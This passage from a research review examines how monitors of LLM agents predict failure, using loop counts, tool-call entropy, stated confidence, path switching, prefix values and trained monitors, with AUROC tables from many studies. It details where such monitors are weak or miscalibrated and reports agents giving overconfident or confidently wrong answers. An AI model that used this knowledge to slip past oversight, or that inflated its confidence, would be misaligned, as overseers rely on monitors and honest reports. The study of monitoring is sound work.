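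The measure can't detect an agent that only calls the same tool over and over, because the entropy is then 0, although Khanal and colleagues include looping in their description of a meltdown. They attribute some of the entropy spikes to agents that call one tool repeatedly with small changes to the arguments, but such calls lower the entropy. Their example of disorganised tool use (read, write, read, search, read, write) also stays below the level. In the hosting run, the entropy falls from 1.33 to 0.95 nats when the agent makes its third mail search, which is also when its behaviour becomes less useful.

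In the study's tests of ten open models on 396 tasks, two of the strongest models had the highest meltdown rates. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, typically around steps 17 and 24 respectively. No other model exceeded 4% at any task length. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes get out of control. But Kimi K2.5 completed about 80% of the longest tasks, as DeepSeek V3 did, with a meltdown rate of only 4%. The measure may just be detecting varied tool use, which some successful plans need.

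A low meltdown rate doesn't show that a model was stable, either. GLM-4.5 Air had a rate of 0% on the longest tasks, yet a quarter of those runs ended before it finished even the first part of the task. The surrounding software also stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, which cut short the most obvious loops.

Khanal and colleagues have not tested whether the onset of a meltdown predicts failure. They plan to measure precision and recall once they have labelled enough runs by hand, and for now have set the thresholds automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks. Their published rates do limit how high recall could be. On the longest tasks, the ten models failed in 48% of runs on average and had meltdowns in 3.6%. Even if every run with a meltdown failed, an alarm based on meltdowns would catch fewer than one failure in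 ten. Llama 3.1 8B failed in 92% of runs with a meltdown rate of 0%. The published rates don't determine precision, because they don't show how many runs with meltdowns also failed. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of runs and failed in 20%, but these might be the same runs or entirely different ones.

### Different work, different tool use

A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every kind of task. Many document runs may need only four to eight calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. An alarm that compares two separate windows of five calls can't go off until the tenth call, so those document runs would end before then.

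Reliability also declined differently in each kind of work. On software tasks, most of the drop in the average partial-credit score had occurred by the 5-to-30-minute tasks, where the average was 0.59. Web research scores fell less, from 0.80 on the shortest tasks to 0.63 on the longest. Models also differed in which kind of work they did worse on. On tasks longer than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68% of the web research and 12% of the software work, while GLM-4.5 Air completed 50% of the web research and 77% of the software work.

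Khanal and colleagues also gave the agents a notebook tool for recording what they had learned. It did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the longer tasks. Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14, Mistral 24B lost 0.13, and the other eight models lost 0.08 or less. The researchers suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space in the context.

They also interpret a rise in the variance of success rates between tasks as a sign of capability, which is more doubtful. For the four strongest models, this variance was 2.4 to 2.6 times as large on long tasks as on short ones, but most of the ratio follows from average success alone. If each run either succeeds or fails, with an average success rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and small near 0% and 100%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, which by itself would multiply the variance by 2.4,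 close to the reported 2.6. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which would multiply it by 0.31, compared with a reported 0.26. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent's behaviour is erratic.

### Do repeats predict failure?

The best results for repetition as a warning sign come from a simple agent. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on household, navigation and cooking tasks in text-based simulations. Jev is a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. The researchers looked for cases where Jev repeated an action in the same situation, because repeating an action can make sense once the situation has changed. In one run, Jev kept opening, closing and examining a microwave that contained the tomato it needed.

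| Tasks | Runs with repeats | Failed runs with repeats | All failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (134) | 44 | 30 | 30 |
| Navigation (100) | 64 | 61 | 61 |
| Cooking (100) | 51 | 44 | 46 |

Repeats occurred in 135 of the 137 failed runs and in 24 of the 197 successful ones. Precision was 68% on household tasks, where Jev usually succeeded, and 95% on navigation tasks, where it usually failed. Recall was nearly perfect partly because each run could last for 100 actions, which gave an agent that never found the solution plenty of time to repeat itself. A model that writes out its reasoning might also get stuck in less obvious ways, such as trying several different approaches that all fail.

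Counting calls is much less informative. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, found a correlation of −0.18 between the number of tool calls and success, so the number of calls explains about 3% of the variation in outcomes. The differences between models were larger. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls and answered 23% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and answered 41% correctly. Weaker models often called similar tools again without getting new information. A high count may therefore help identify a weak model without showing which of its runs will fail.

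### Loops and detours in successful runs

Successful agents also loop. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten phone apps. The researchers mapped each app as a graph of screens linked by actions. Eleven models attempted every task twice on real Android phones, once with a brief instruction and once with a detailed one, with up to 15 actions per attempt. An AI evaluator compared video of each step with the graph and labelled the step as on the path, a deviation, a return to the path, or no progress. Human experts checked a sample of the labels.

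An alarm for any deviation or loop would have gone off in 51.24% of the 1,294 successful runs. Loops alone were a more specific sign of failure. They occurred in about 65% of failed runs, compared with 21% of successful runs under detailed instructions and 27% under brief ones. The presence of a loop, used as a yes-or-no signal, has an AUROC of about 0.7.

Since 65% of the runs failed, about 83% of loop alarms would have been right. If an agent failed only 20% of the time, the same detection rates would make about 40% of alarms right. Even the 0.7 may be too high for live monitoring, because Zhang and colleagues looked for loops over the whole run. Failed runs probably used all 15 actions more often, which gave them more room for a loop, and some tasks and models are more prone to both loops and failure.

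Agents that recover quickly from a deviation are also more likely to succeed. The researchers compared runs of the same task that had left the path at a similar point after similar progress. Those that returned within three decisions succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 13% for those that did not. But even among the 1,301 runs that recovered from every deviation, only 408 succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks, more than any other model, but returned to the path after only 56–58% of its deviations. GUI-Owl, a small model built for operating screens, returned after 82–83% but completed only 17–24% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have avoided the easy mistakes, so the deviations it did make were harder to undo. Ranking agents by recovery rate alone would therefore wrongly place GUI-Owl above GPT-5.6 Sol.

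### Which warnings fired, and when?

Li and colleagues combined several counts into a warning system. They ran three cooperating agents, an orchestrator, a searcher and one that executed code, on 165 general-assistant problems from GAIA. Each run could take up to eight steps. They called a result usable if the orchestrator had marked its final response as usable, whether or not it was correct. Their totals imply the following:

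| | No usable answer | Usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one warning | 56 | 27 | 83 |
| No warning | 11 | 71 | 82 |
| Total | 67 | 98 | 165 |

The warnings caught 84% of the failures, and 67% of the warned runs failed. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, the warnings had an AUROC of 0.78. Having any warning correlated with failure at 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the tool error rate and 0.18 for the number of tool calls. Combining the patterns therefore worked better than using either measure alone.

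Loop warnings appeared in 56 runs, about a third of the total. Less common warnings were for steps that found little new, streaks of failed calls, missing evidence, code that produced no usable output, and near-duplicate searches that the system had blocked. Loops are linked to failure partly because the system could end a run for looping and then count it as a failure. In one such run, the agents kept reopening the same two poetry websites, and the final status was "repeated action loop".

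In failed runs with a warning, the agents spent much of their computation after the first warning. On average, 54.5% of a run's tokens came after it on the easiest problems, 63.8% on the middle level and 46.8% on the hardest. Li and colleagues describe this as an opportunity to intervene. They do not report this share for the 27 warned runs that ended with a usable answer, where the later tokens may have helped produce that answer.

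Usable answers were often wrong. Li and colleagues had a small model compare 30 of them with the reference solutions, and it marked only 12 correct. If that is typical, many of the 71 runs with neither a warning nor an apparent failure still gave a wrong answer. In one example, the agents had no tool errors and returned a clean final response, but the evidence they had collected barely supported it. In another, code execution failed three times and triggered a warning, but earlier sources supported the final answer well. Tool errors were also most common on the easiest problems, where 19% of results were errors, compared with 10–11% on the others.

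These warnings seem best at detecting runs that will never finish. They are probably much weaker at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the study did not test this directly.

### When the tools themselves are at fault

A tool can return false information without reporting an error, and the log will then look orderly. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how much damage this does. Their agents had up to eight steps to answer HotpotQA questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia pages. The instructions and tools stayed the same, but the searches returned different things. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the correct ones:

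| What the searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Relevant pages | 44.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Unrelated passages every time | 4.7 |
| Plausible but wrong pages every time | 9.5 |
| A wrong page first, then relevant pages | 39.1 |

Persistently bad evidence was worse than none. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 52.7 with no evidence but only 2.8 with unrelated passages. It also used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when given those passages, so an unusually long run was a visible sign of trouble. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

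The researchers then tried to predict failure from the first tool interaction alone. A simple statistical model used the length of the text, words that express uncertainty, and the overlap in wording among the question, the search and the returned page. On questions it had not seen, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. Runs were more likely to succeed when the title of the returned page matched the search and the question.

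Much of this success probably came from recognising bad search results, which is useful but different from recognising that an agent's reasoning has gone wrong. The data mixed runs that received relevant pages, unrelated pages, and plausible but wrong pages, and bad pages caused most runs to fail. A predictor given only the kind of page each run received would have an AUROC of about 0.79, based on Qwen2.5-7B's exact-match rate for each kind. Without the unrelated pages, the measured AUROC was 0.75, and the same calculation gives 0.71.

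The prediction also depended on the searches continuing to return bad evidence. When the first search returned a wrong page and later ones worked normally, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. A poor first result is therefore a reason to check the later results, but it isn't enough to assume the run will fail.

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, also found that first steps matter. They studied small open models working alone and in teams, mostly on mathematics, code and knowledge questions, but also on two sets of tasks that required tools. On the tool tasks, higher entropy in the tool calls was associated with lower accuracy, and most of the predictive information in the first round came from the first reasoning step. Entropy here means the model's uncertainty about its next token, so it measures confidence rather than how varied the tools are.

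On the reasoning tasks, entropy fell sharply after the first round and then hardly changed, and extending the work from two rounds to five rarely improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a team's result is largely determined in the first round and that high entropy causes errors. The causal claim is less secure because they inferred it from recorded runs, where harder questions could both raise entropy and lower accuracy. Their estimates of the effect of total first-round entropy on accuracy were close to zero and differed in sign. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, higher average entropy was associated with success.

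### Does an agent say so when its sources look bad?

An agent that notices a faulty source might mention it, and a monitor could look for such mentions. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tools of twelve agent systems with a simulator that wrote a new document for every query. The simulator could make the documents look untrustworthy, make them irrelevant or fill them with false claims, one fault at a time. The systems attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 harder search questions from BrowseComp-Plus in seven conditions.

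The search agents differed widely in how they responded to bad documents. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, answered 78–80% of the questions correctly whether its sources looked respectable or like clickbait from known fake-news sites. The untrustworthy-looking sources did no harm here because they were still factually correct. But when every document was irrelevant, Search-R1's rate of confident wrong answers rose from 20% to 79%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano more often declined to answer at low reasoning effort, and at high effort they tended to keep searching until they had used all 100 permitted calls.

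For these models, running out of calls was therefore an imperfect sign of bad evidence. GPT-5 mini at high effort used up its calls in 63% of runs when every source looked untrustworthy, but also in 32% when every document was sound. AutoRefine, a small search agent, used almost the same amount of computation whatever the quality of its documents, so counting its calls would not help detect bad ones.

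False documents were more dangerous than irrelevant ones for some systems. SpiqaDR, another small search agent, declined to answer in 38% of runs when the documents were irrelevant, but in only 15% when they were relevant but false. An agent can build an answer from a relevant false document, so its next steps can look normal.

Rousseau and colleagues used a judge model to check a random sample of about 15,400 reasoning steps for expressions of doubt. Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never commented on the quality of a document. SpiqaDR often noted that documents were irrelevant but seldom questioned whether a source was trustworthy or true. Results for the GPT-5 models are not directly comparable because the judge had only summaries of their reasoning.

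Expressing doubt did not clearly lead to better answers. When all of its documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR flagged this in nearly 80% of the sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of them on HotpotQA, yet it still gave a confident wrong answer in 52% of runs. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, where Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in the first step of runs that later failed. An agent's comment that its evidence looks poor is worth recording, but a monitor also has to check whether the agent then looks for better evidence or declines to answer.

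## How early in a run do the signals become informative?

An earlier alarm can save more of a run. Most of the results so far describe either a finished run or a single early step, so they don't show how a signal changes during a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues tracked several signals through long web searches.

### From the first search to the answer

The study covers five open models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. They attempted 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Each model attempted every question eight times, for a total of about 25,800 runs.

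With every tool call, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also calculated four signals from token probabilities, including entropy and perplexity (how improbable the chosen words were on average). They marked 11 points in each run, from 0% to 100% of its steps, and tested how well the signals up to each point predicted the run's result. They left out runs of fewer than 11 steps, calculated the AUROC for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged the 15 values.

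Stated confidence was the best signal at every stage of a run. Its average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90%, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. Kimi K2.6 was above average at the halfway point, with 0.67, but had the lowest final figure, 0.82.

Li and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on all five signals combined, and none beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest confidence score so far, instead of the latest one, raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62.

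For two of the models, they also compared final confidence with ten measures of disagreement between the eight runs. Confidence did better on both sets of web-search questions. On BrowseComp, it scored 0.90 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.92 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the best disagreement measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, semantic entropy, a disagreement measure, did better than confidence, scoring 0.78 against 0.76 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.82 against 0.74 for GLM-4.7. The final confidence from one run was therefore about as informative as the disagreement between eight runs.

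These results are harder to interpret because the confidence score in Li and colleagues' main experiment was the agent's estimate of how likely the current step was to bring useful information. An agent that is about to open a promising page could reasonably say 90% even if it expects to fail in the end. They therefore tried two questions about the final answer on Qwen3.5-122B, and confidence again became informative only near the end of the run. But in both questions the model had to assume that it would continue on its current path, so its answers left out the chance of succeeding by another path.

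Repeated failed searches were a somewhat better early signal than the model's own confidence. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, look for them in GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs. At the halfway point, this check had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's confidence. By the end, confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the check.

### Path switching

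Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so an agent's confidence halfway through a run may apply to a path it will soon leave.

In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its first four searches tried different combinations of these clues, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. It then found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95% over the last three steps. An alarm set to go off below 60% would have flagged this successful run halfway through.

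To find switches, the researchers searched the agents' text for 24 patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs (8.5 per run on average), 70% of runs on the Chinese questions (4.7) and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3). The real numbers are probably higher, since this search misses about a quarter of switches.

They then lined up the runs by their last detected switch. In the five steps before the switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. When the answer was right, final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, and when the answer was wrong, it was 6 points below that average.

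Hard questions could both increase switching and make confidence less informative, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison within three levels of difficulty, using GLM-4.7's runs on BrowseComp. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the change, because the AUROC rose at every level, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

These results don't show that switching makes early confidence uninformative. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative. An agent may also stop switching because it has found a convincing answer, and finding that answer could make its confidence informative. A comparison of runs with and without switches at the same stage would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report one. Early prediction was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam,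 where switching was much rarer.

An experiment could test the explanation by changing how often agents switch. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers changed the switching rate by giving agents a prepared history of failed searches. In one comparison with a neutral history of similar length, the failed searches reduced switching by 63.5 percentage points, although they had almost no effect on a MiniMax model. If path switching is the cause, confidence should predict the result earlier when agents switch less.

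### Why might command-line tasks be different?

Confidence was more informative midway on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on these tasks with its average on the three research benchmarks:

| Model and task | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
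| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from lasting changes to the environment. A search agent that drops a bad idea loses only the steps it has used, whereas a command can alter or delete a file that later steps need. Early decisions should then influence the result more, and changing direction should be harder. Consistent with this, agents switched paths in 50% of command-line runs, an average of 2.1 times per run.

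But agents switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam, where midway confidence predicted outcomes poorly, so the frequency of switching can't be the whole explanation. The keyword detector may work less well on command-line runs, since Li and colleagues checked it against human labels only on BrowseComp. TerminalBench may also have a wider mix of easy and hard tasks, which would make failures easier to predict without any information about how a run is going.

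### An alarm that is nearly always on

Only 31% of the research runs succeeded, but the agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end. Some of the gap at the halfway point may come from the wording of the question, since a step can be useful in a run that fails.

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate among runs with similar confidence, was 0.46 at the halfway point and 0.34 at the end. Average confidence across all runs exceeded the overall success rate by almost exactly the same amounts. Confidence was therefore too high, on average, in essentially every group of runs, because an underconfident group would have made the calibration error larger than the overall difference.

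Overconfidence doesn't change the AUROC, but it affects any rule with a fixed threshold, such as asking a person for help when confidence falls below 50%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that such decisions depend on the probabilities themselves as well as on their ranking.

Li and colleagues report precision and recall for two thresholds, averaged over the 15 combinations, in which 62% of runs failed on average. For 100 runs, their figures correspond to roughly the following:

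| Alarm | Failed runs flagged (of 62) | Successful runs flagged (of 38) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 90% at halfway | 60 | 33 | 64% |
| Confidence below 80% at halfway | 38 | 18 | 68% |
| Confidence below 90% at the end | 47 | 6 | 88% |
| Confidence below 80% at the end | 29 | 1 | 95% |

The first alarm has a recall of 96%, but it flags 93 of the 100 runs. Flagging every run would catch all the failures with a precision of 62%, so the monitor improves precision by only two percentage points. At the end of a run, the same threshold misses more failures but wrongly flags only about one in six successful runs.

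### Halfway through what?

A live monitor can't measure signals at exactly 50% or 90% of a run, as the tests did, because the run's length isn't known until it ends. It can use final confidence, because the agent's answer marks the last step.

Measuring progress as a share of the finished run can also reveal the outcome to a monitor. Suppose one run succeeds after 20 steps and another fails after 80. A monitor tested at the halfway point has 10 steps of the successful run and 40 of the failed one. The failed run will probably contain more errors and repeated searches by then simply because it has taken more steps. A live monitor at step 10 would have 10 steps of each.

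*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared testing a monitor after a percentage of the run with testing it after a fixed number of turns. The monitor, rebuilt from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), learns which kinds of action tend to follow one another. On runs by a coding agent, its AUROC was 0.63 after 25% of the run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of work. The total length of the run, which a live monitor doesn't know, gave an AUROC of 0.61 alone.

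This leak usually makes early signals look better than they are, so it doesn't undermine the finding that they are weak. It could have contributed to the small gain from using the lowest confidence so far, since a longer run has more chances to produce a low score. It could also explain some of the better results on command-line tasks, if confidence tends to fall as runs get longer.

Counting steps avoids the leak but introduces another complication. Runs that finish early drop out, so the runs still going at step 40 may fail more often than those at step 10. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines calibration separately for each checkpoint $t$, over only the runs that reach it:

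$$\Pr\left(\text{success} \mid \hat R_t = r\right) = r,$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the estimated chance of success at that checkpoint. Among runs that reach step 40 with an estimate of 70%, about 70% should succeed, even if an estimate of 70% at step 10 would need a different correction.

### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Other studies agree that early prediction is weak, but they don't all find that it improves sharply at the end. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. At three points in each run, a second agent built on the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Halfway through, the AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. When a reviewing agent judged the finished code, the AUROC was only 0.58,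 0.55 and 0.51, respectively.

The difference may be partly because a search agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, whereas the code reviewers could read the code but not run the tests that decided the outcome. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval around the 0.58 ran from 0.46 to 0.70.

The estimates became more pessimistic as the work went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average fell from 58% one quarter of the way into a run to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate of 27%. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A monitor that treated falling confidence as a warning would have flagged nearly every run by this model.

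Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, avoided the problem of unknown run length by asking models for their confidence after every tool call. They tested ten models, now outdated, on 499 software problems. Most of OpenAI's models became somewhat better at predicting their success as they worked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models improved at first, but then their predictions became less accurate than at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and rose more slowly to the same level on tasks they failed.

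Here too, much apparent early prediction may come from recognising hard tasks. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent fails one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and a predictor based only on these two rates has an AUROC of 0.90.

To remove this effect, the researchers compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. In about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a simple predictor based on the agent's behaviour gave these AUROCs:

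| Turns completed | Comparing all runs | Comparing runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The signal in the last column is weak but real, and it grows as the run continues. It also grew between the first and tenth turns in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so short runs dropping out are not the only cause. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, the same-task figure stayed at about 0.50 up to turn 20. On another benchmark with 17 models, the failures of stronger models were generally harder to predict, and the figures for the two strongest were slightly below 0.50. Results from weak agents may therefore overstate how much warning stronger agents would give.

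Stated confidence has the same problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three reasons why confidence might match the outcome: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. In tests of Qwen2.5-7B in a text-based household simulation, the model's confidence over the first three steps ranked tasks by difficulty with an AUROC of 0.83, but separated good from bad attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.61. Over whole runs, the step number alone predicted the outcome better than confidence did, because most late steps belong to failing runs.

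*TRACER* (2026) reports much earlier warnings. For two Gemini 2.5 models, its combined uncertainty score typically crossed the alarm threshold 3.3–12.5% of the way through a run, while other measures often took until 25–60%. But these figures cover only failed runs. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would look even faster, so the figures mean little without the same figures for successful runs.

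### Is the outcome still open?

Signals early in a run could be weak because the outcome is still undecided, in which case no monitor could predict it well. Or the run could already be bound to fail without the signals showing it. Path switching fits the first explanation, since an agent that can still change direction can recover.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to tell the two apart on coding tasks. They took a failed run, restored the files and conversation as they were after a given step, and let the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

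$$V(h_t) = \Pr\left(\text{success} \mid h_t\right),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. No signal based on the same history can rank runs better than $V(h_t)$ does, so it sets the limit for any monitor at that step.

They did this for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, all on tasks that the model sometimes solved. The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In one run, the agent turned to the wrong part of the code after a file search at step 6. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did. About six steps after the largest drop, the researchers could typically be confident that the chance of success was below 15%. Results for a second, weaker model were similar, with the largest drop at 27%.

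In these coding runs, the outcome was often nearly settled before the halfway point. This agrees with the earlier finding that faults tend to enter early, and it suggests that a run can already be lost while its midway signals are still weak. The runs also raise doubt about the explanation based on lasting changes. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to a file, and the decisive action was usually reading something, so the agent had adopted a wrong idea before it had changed much that would be hard to undo.

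The method could not trace the failure to a single step in 30 of the 47 runs, because the agent's chance of success fell in several smaller drops. The continuations also had only the steps left in the original budget. When the researchers restored the full budget, the largest drop came at a later step in some runs.

Search tasks may work differently, because an agent can recover from a wrong idea with one good query. Restarting search agents from just before and just after they switch paths would show how much of the outcome is still undecided. If most of it is, even a perfect monitor could predict little at the halfway point, but a better monitor could detect more if the outcome is usually settled by then.

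## Can a trained monitor warn better than a single signal?

A monitor can learn warning signs from past runs instead of relying on a predefined signal. In Li and colleagues' web-search experiments, classifiers trained on five signals did no better than the agent's stated confidence alone. Other monitors learn from the full text of a run or from the model's internal calculations, which contain far more information than those five signals.

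### Learning from the final result

An operator often knows whether each past run succeeded but seldom knows which step went wrong, because someone would have to read the whole trajectory to find out. The usual solution is to cut each run into prefixes (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) and label every prefix with the run's final result. The monitor then learns to estimate the risk of failure, $r$, for each prefix.

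These labels make sense as forecasts. Suppose 100 runs of the hosting task begin by listing the same folder, and 30 of them fail. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise the average penalty

$$-0.3\ln r - 0.7\ln(1-r),$$

which is smallest at $r = 0.3$. The monitor learns that 30% of runs with this opening fail, which is correct.

The labels are wrong if we take them to mean that each step was faulty. Listing the folder was a sensible first step in all 100 runs, including the 30 that failed. The forecasts also become less dependable in practice, because long prefixes are almost never identical. A monitor trained on only a few thousand examples can mistake a harmless detail that happened to appear in failed runs for a warning sign.

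Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, measured how much of a failed run seems relevant to the failure. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 read 100 complete failed runs from each of five collections and rated every turn's contribution from 1 to 5. Only 4.7–11.3% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more. On average, the first such turn came 59–84% of the way through the run. A human annotator who rated 50 of the runs without seeing the models' scores found a similar pattern.

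This seems to conflict with findings by Wang and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues that failed runs usually go wrong in their first third. The tasks were different, but raters may also find it easier to notice the turn where trouble becomes visible than the ordinary-looking turn that caused it. A monitor has the same difficulty, and it has to judge the run before it ends.

### Finding the few turns that matter

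Baidya and colleagues built a monitor that learns which turns to count. A small language model converts the conversation up to each turn into 1,024 numbers. From these, one network gives turn $k$ a risk $s_k$ and another gives it a weight $\pi_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. The prediction for a complete run of $T$ turns is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \pi_k s_k .$$

Training compares only this sum with the final result, so no turn needs its own label. If two routine turns each have a risk of 0.2 and a weight of 0.05, and a third turn has a risk of 0.9 and a weight of 0.9, the prediction is 0.83, of which the routine turns contribute only 0.02.

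The weights depend on the whole run, so another network learns to estimate them during the run. The monitor combines the ten largest contributions so far with the forecast of a simple monitor, which is trained by labeling every prefix of a run with the run's final result. In the full system, a further network learns when to raise the alarm, and the operator can adjust its trade-off between accuracy and speed.

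The table gives the best accuracy each method reached, regardless of how early its alarms came. The first three collections are conversations about customer support, appointment booking and charity donations. The last two are runs by LLM agents, which used simulated apps (AppWorld) or did household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld). The last column shows the LLM that did best for each collection in preliminary tests.

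| Collection | Examples | Simple monitor | With turn weights | Full system | Large LLM as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 24,128 | 69.5% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Booking | 13,524 | 68.9% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Donations | 1,017 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| AppWorld | 4,725 | 74.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| ALFWorld | 11,481 | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

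Turn weights raised accuracy by more than ten points on support and booking conversations, but by only about two points on the agents' runs. Copying the final result onto every prefix therefore did little harm to accuracy for agents. The large LLMs did about as well as the full trained system on AppWorld and better on ALFWorld. But when the researchers scored accuracy and earliness together, the trained system came first on all five collections.

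Waiting for strong evidence made alarms more accurate but later. On ALFWorld, a version that used only the weighted turns reached 96.4% accuracy, but its combined score for accuracy and earliness was 0.69, down from 0.89 when it also used the simple forecast. In the accuracy figures, a false alarm counts the same as a missed failure.

The trained monitor is also far cheaper and faster to run. Each assessment of a conversation cost less than 0.003 cents and took 34–112 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 3 cents and about three to four seconds for GPT-5.2. These figures exclude the cost of collecting and labelling the training runs, which GPT-5.2 did not need.

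### PrefixGuard

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor on 62,227 runs from four benchmarks, with 17 agent programs and 39 models. It processes a run in three stages:

1. A fixed program extracts the tool, its arguments, the result and other details from each step. It converts this text into 4,096 numbers based on the words and word pairs it contains.
2. A small network sorts the step into one of 16 types of event, or 32 for TerminalBench. Training determines what the types mean.
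3. A second network keeps a running summary of the events and updates the risk after each step.

PrefixGuard predicts whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, $H$. If a run has $T$ steps, the label for the prefix that ends at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run fails and } T-t \le H,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $H = 3$, only steps 17 to 20 of a failed 20-step run have the label 1, so the early steps no longer count as failing. With $H = \infty$, every step of a failed run has the label 1, as in the simple method.

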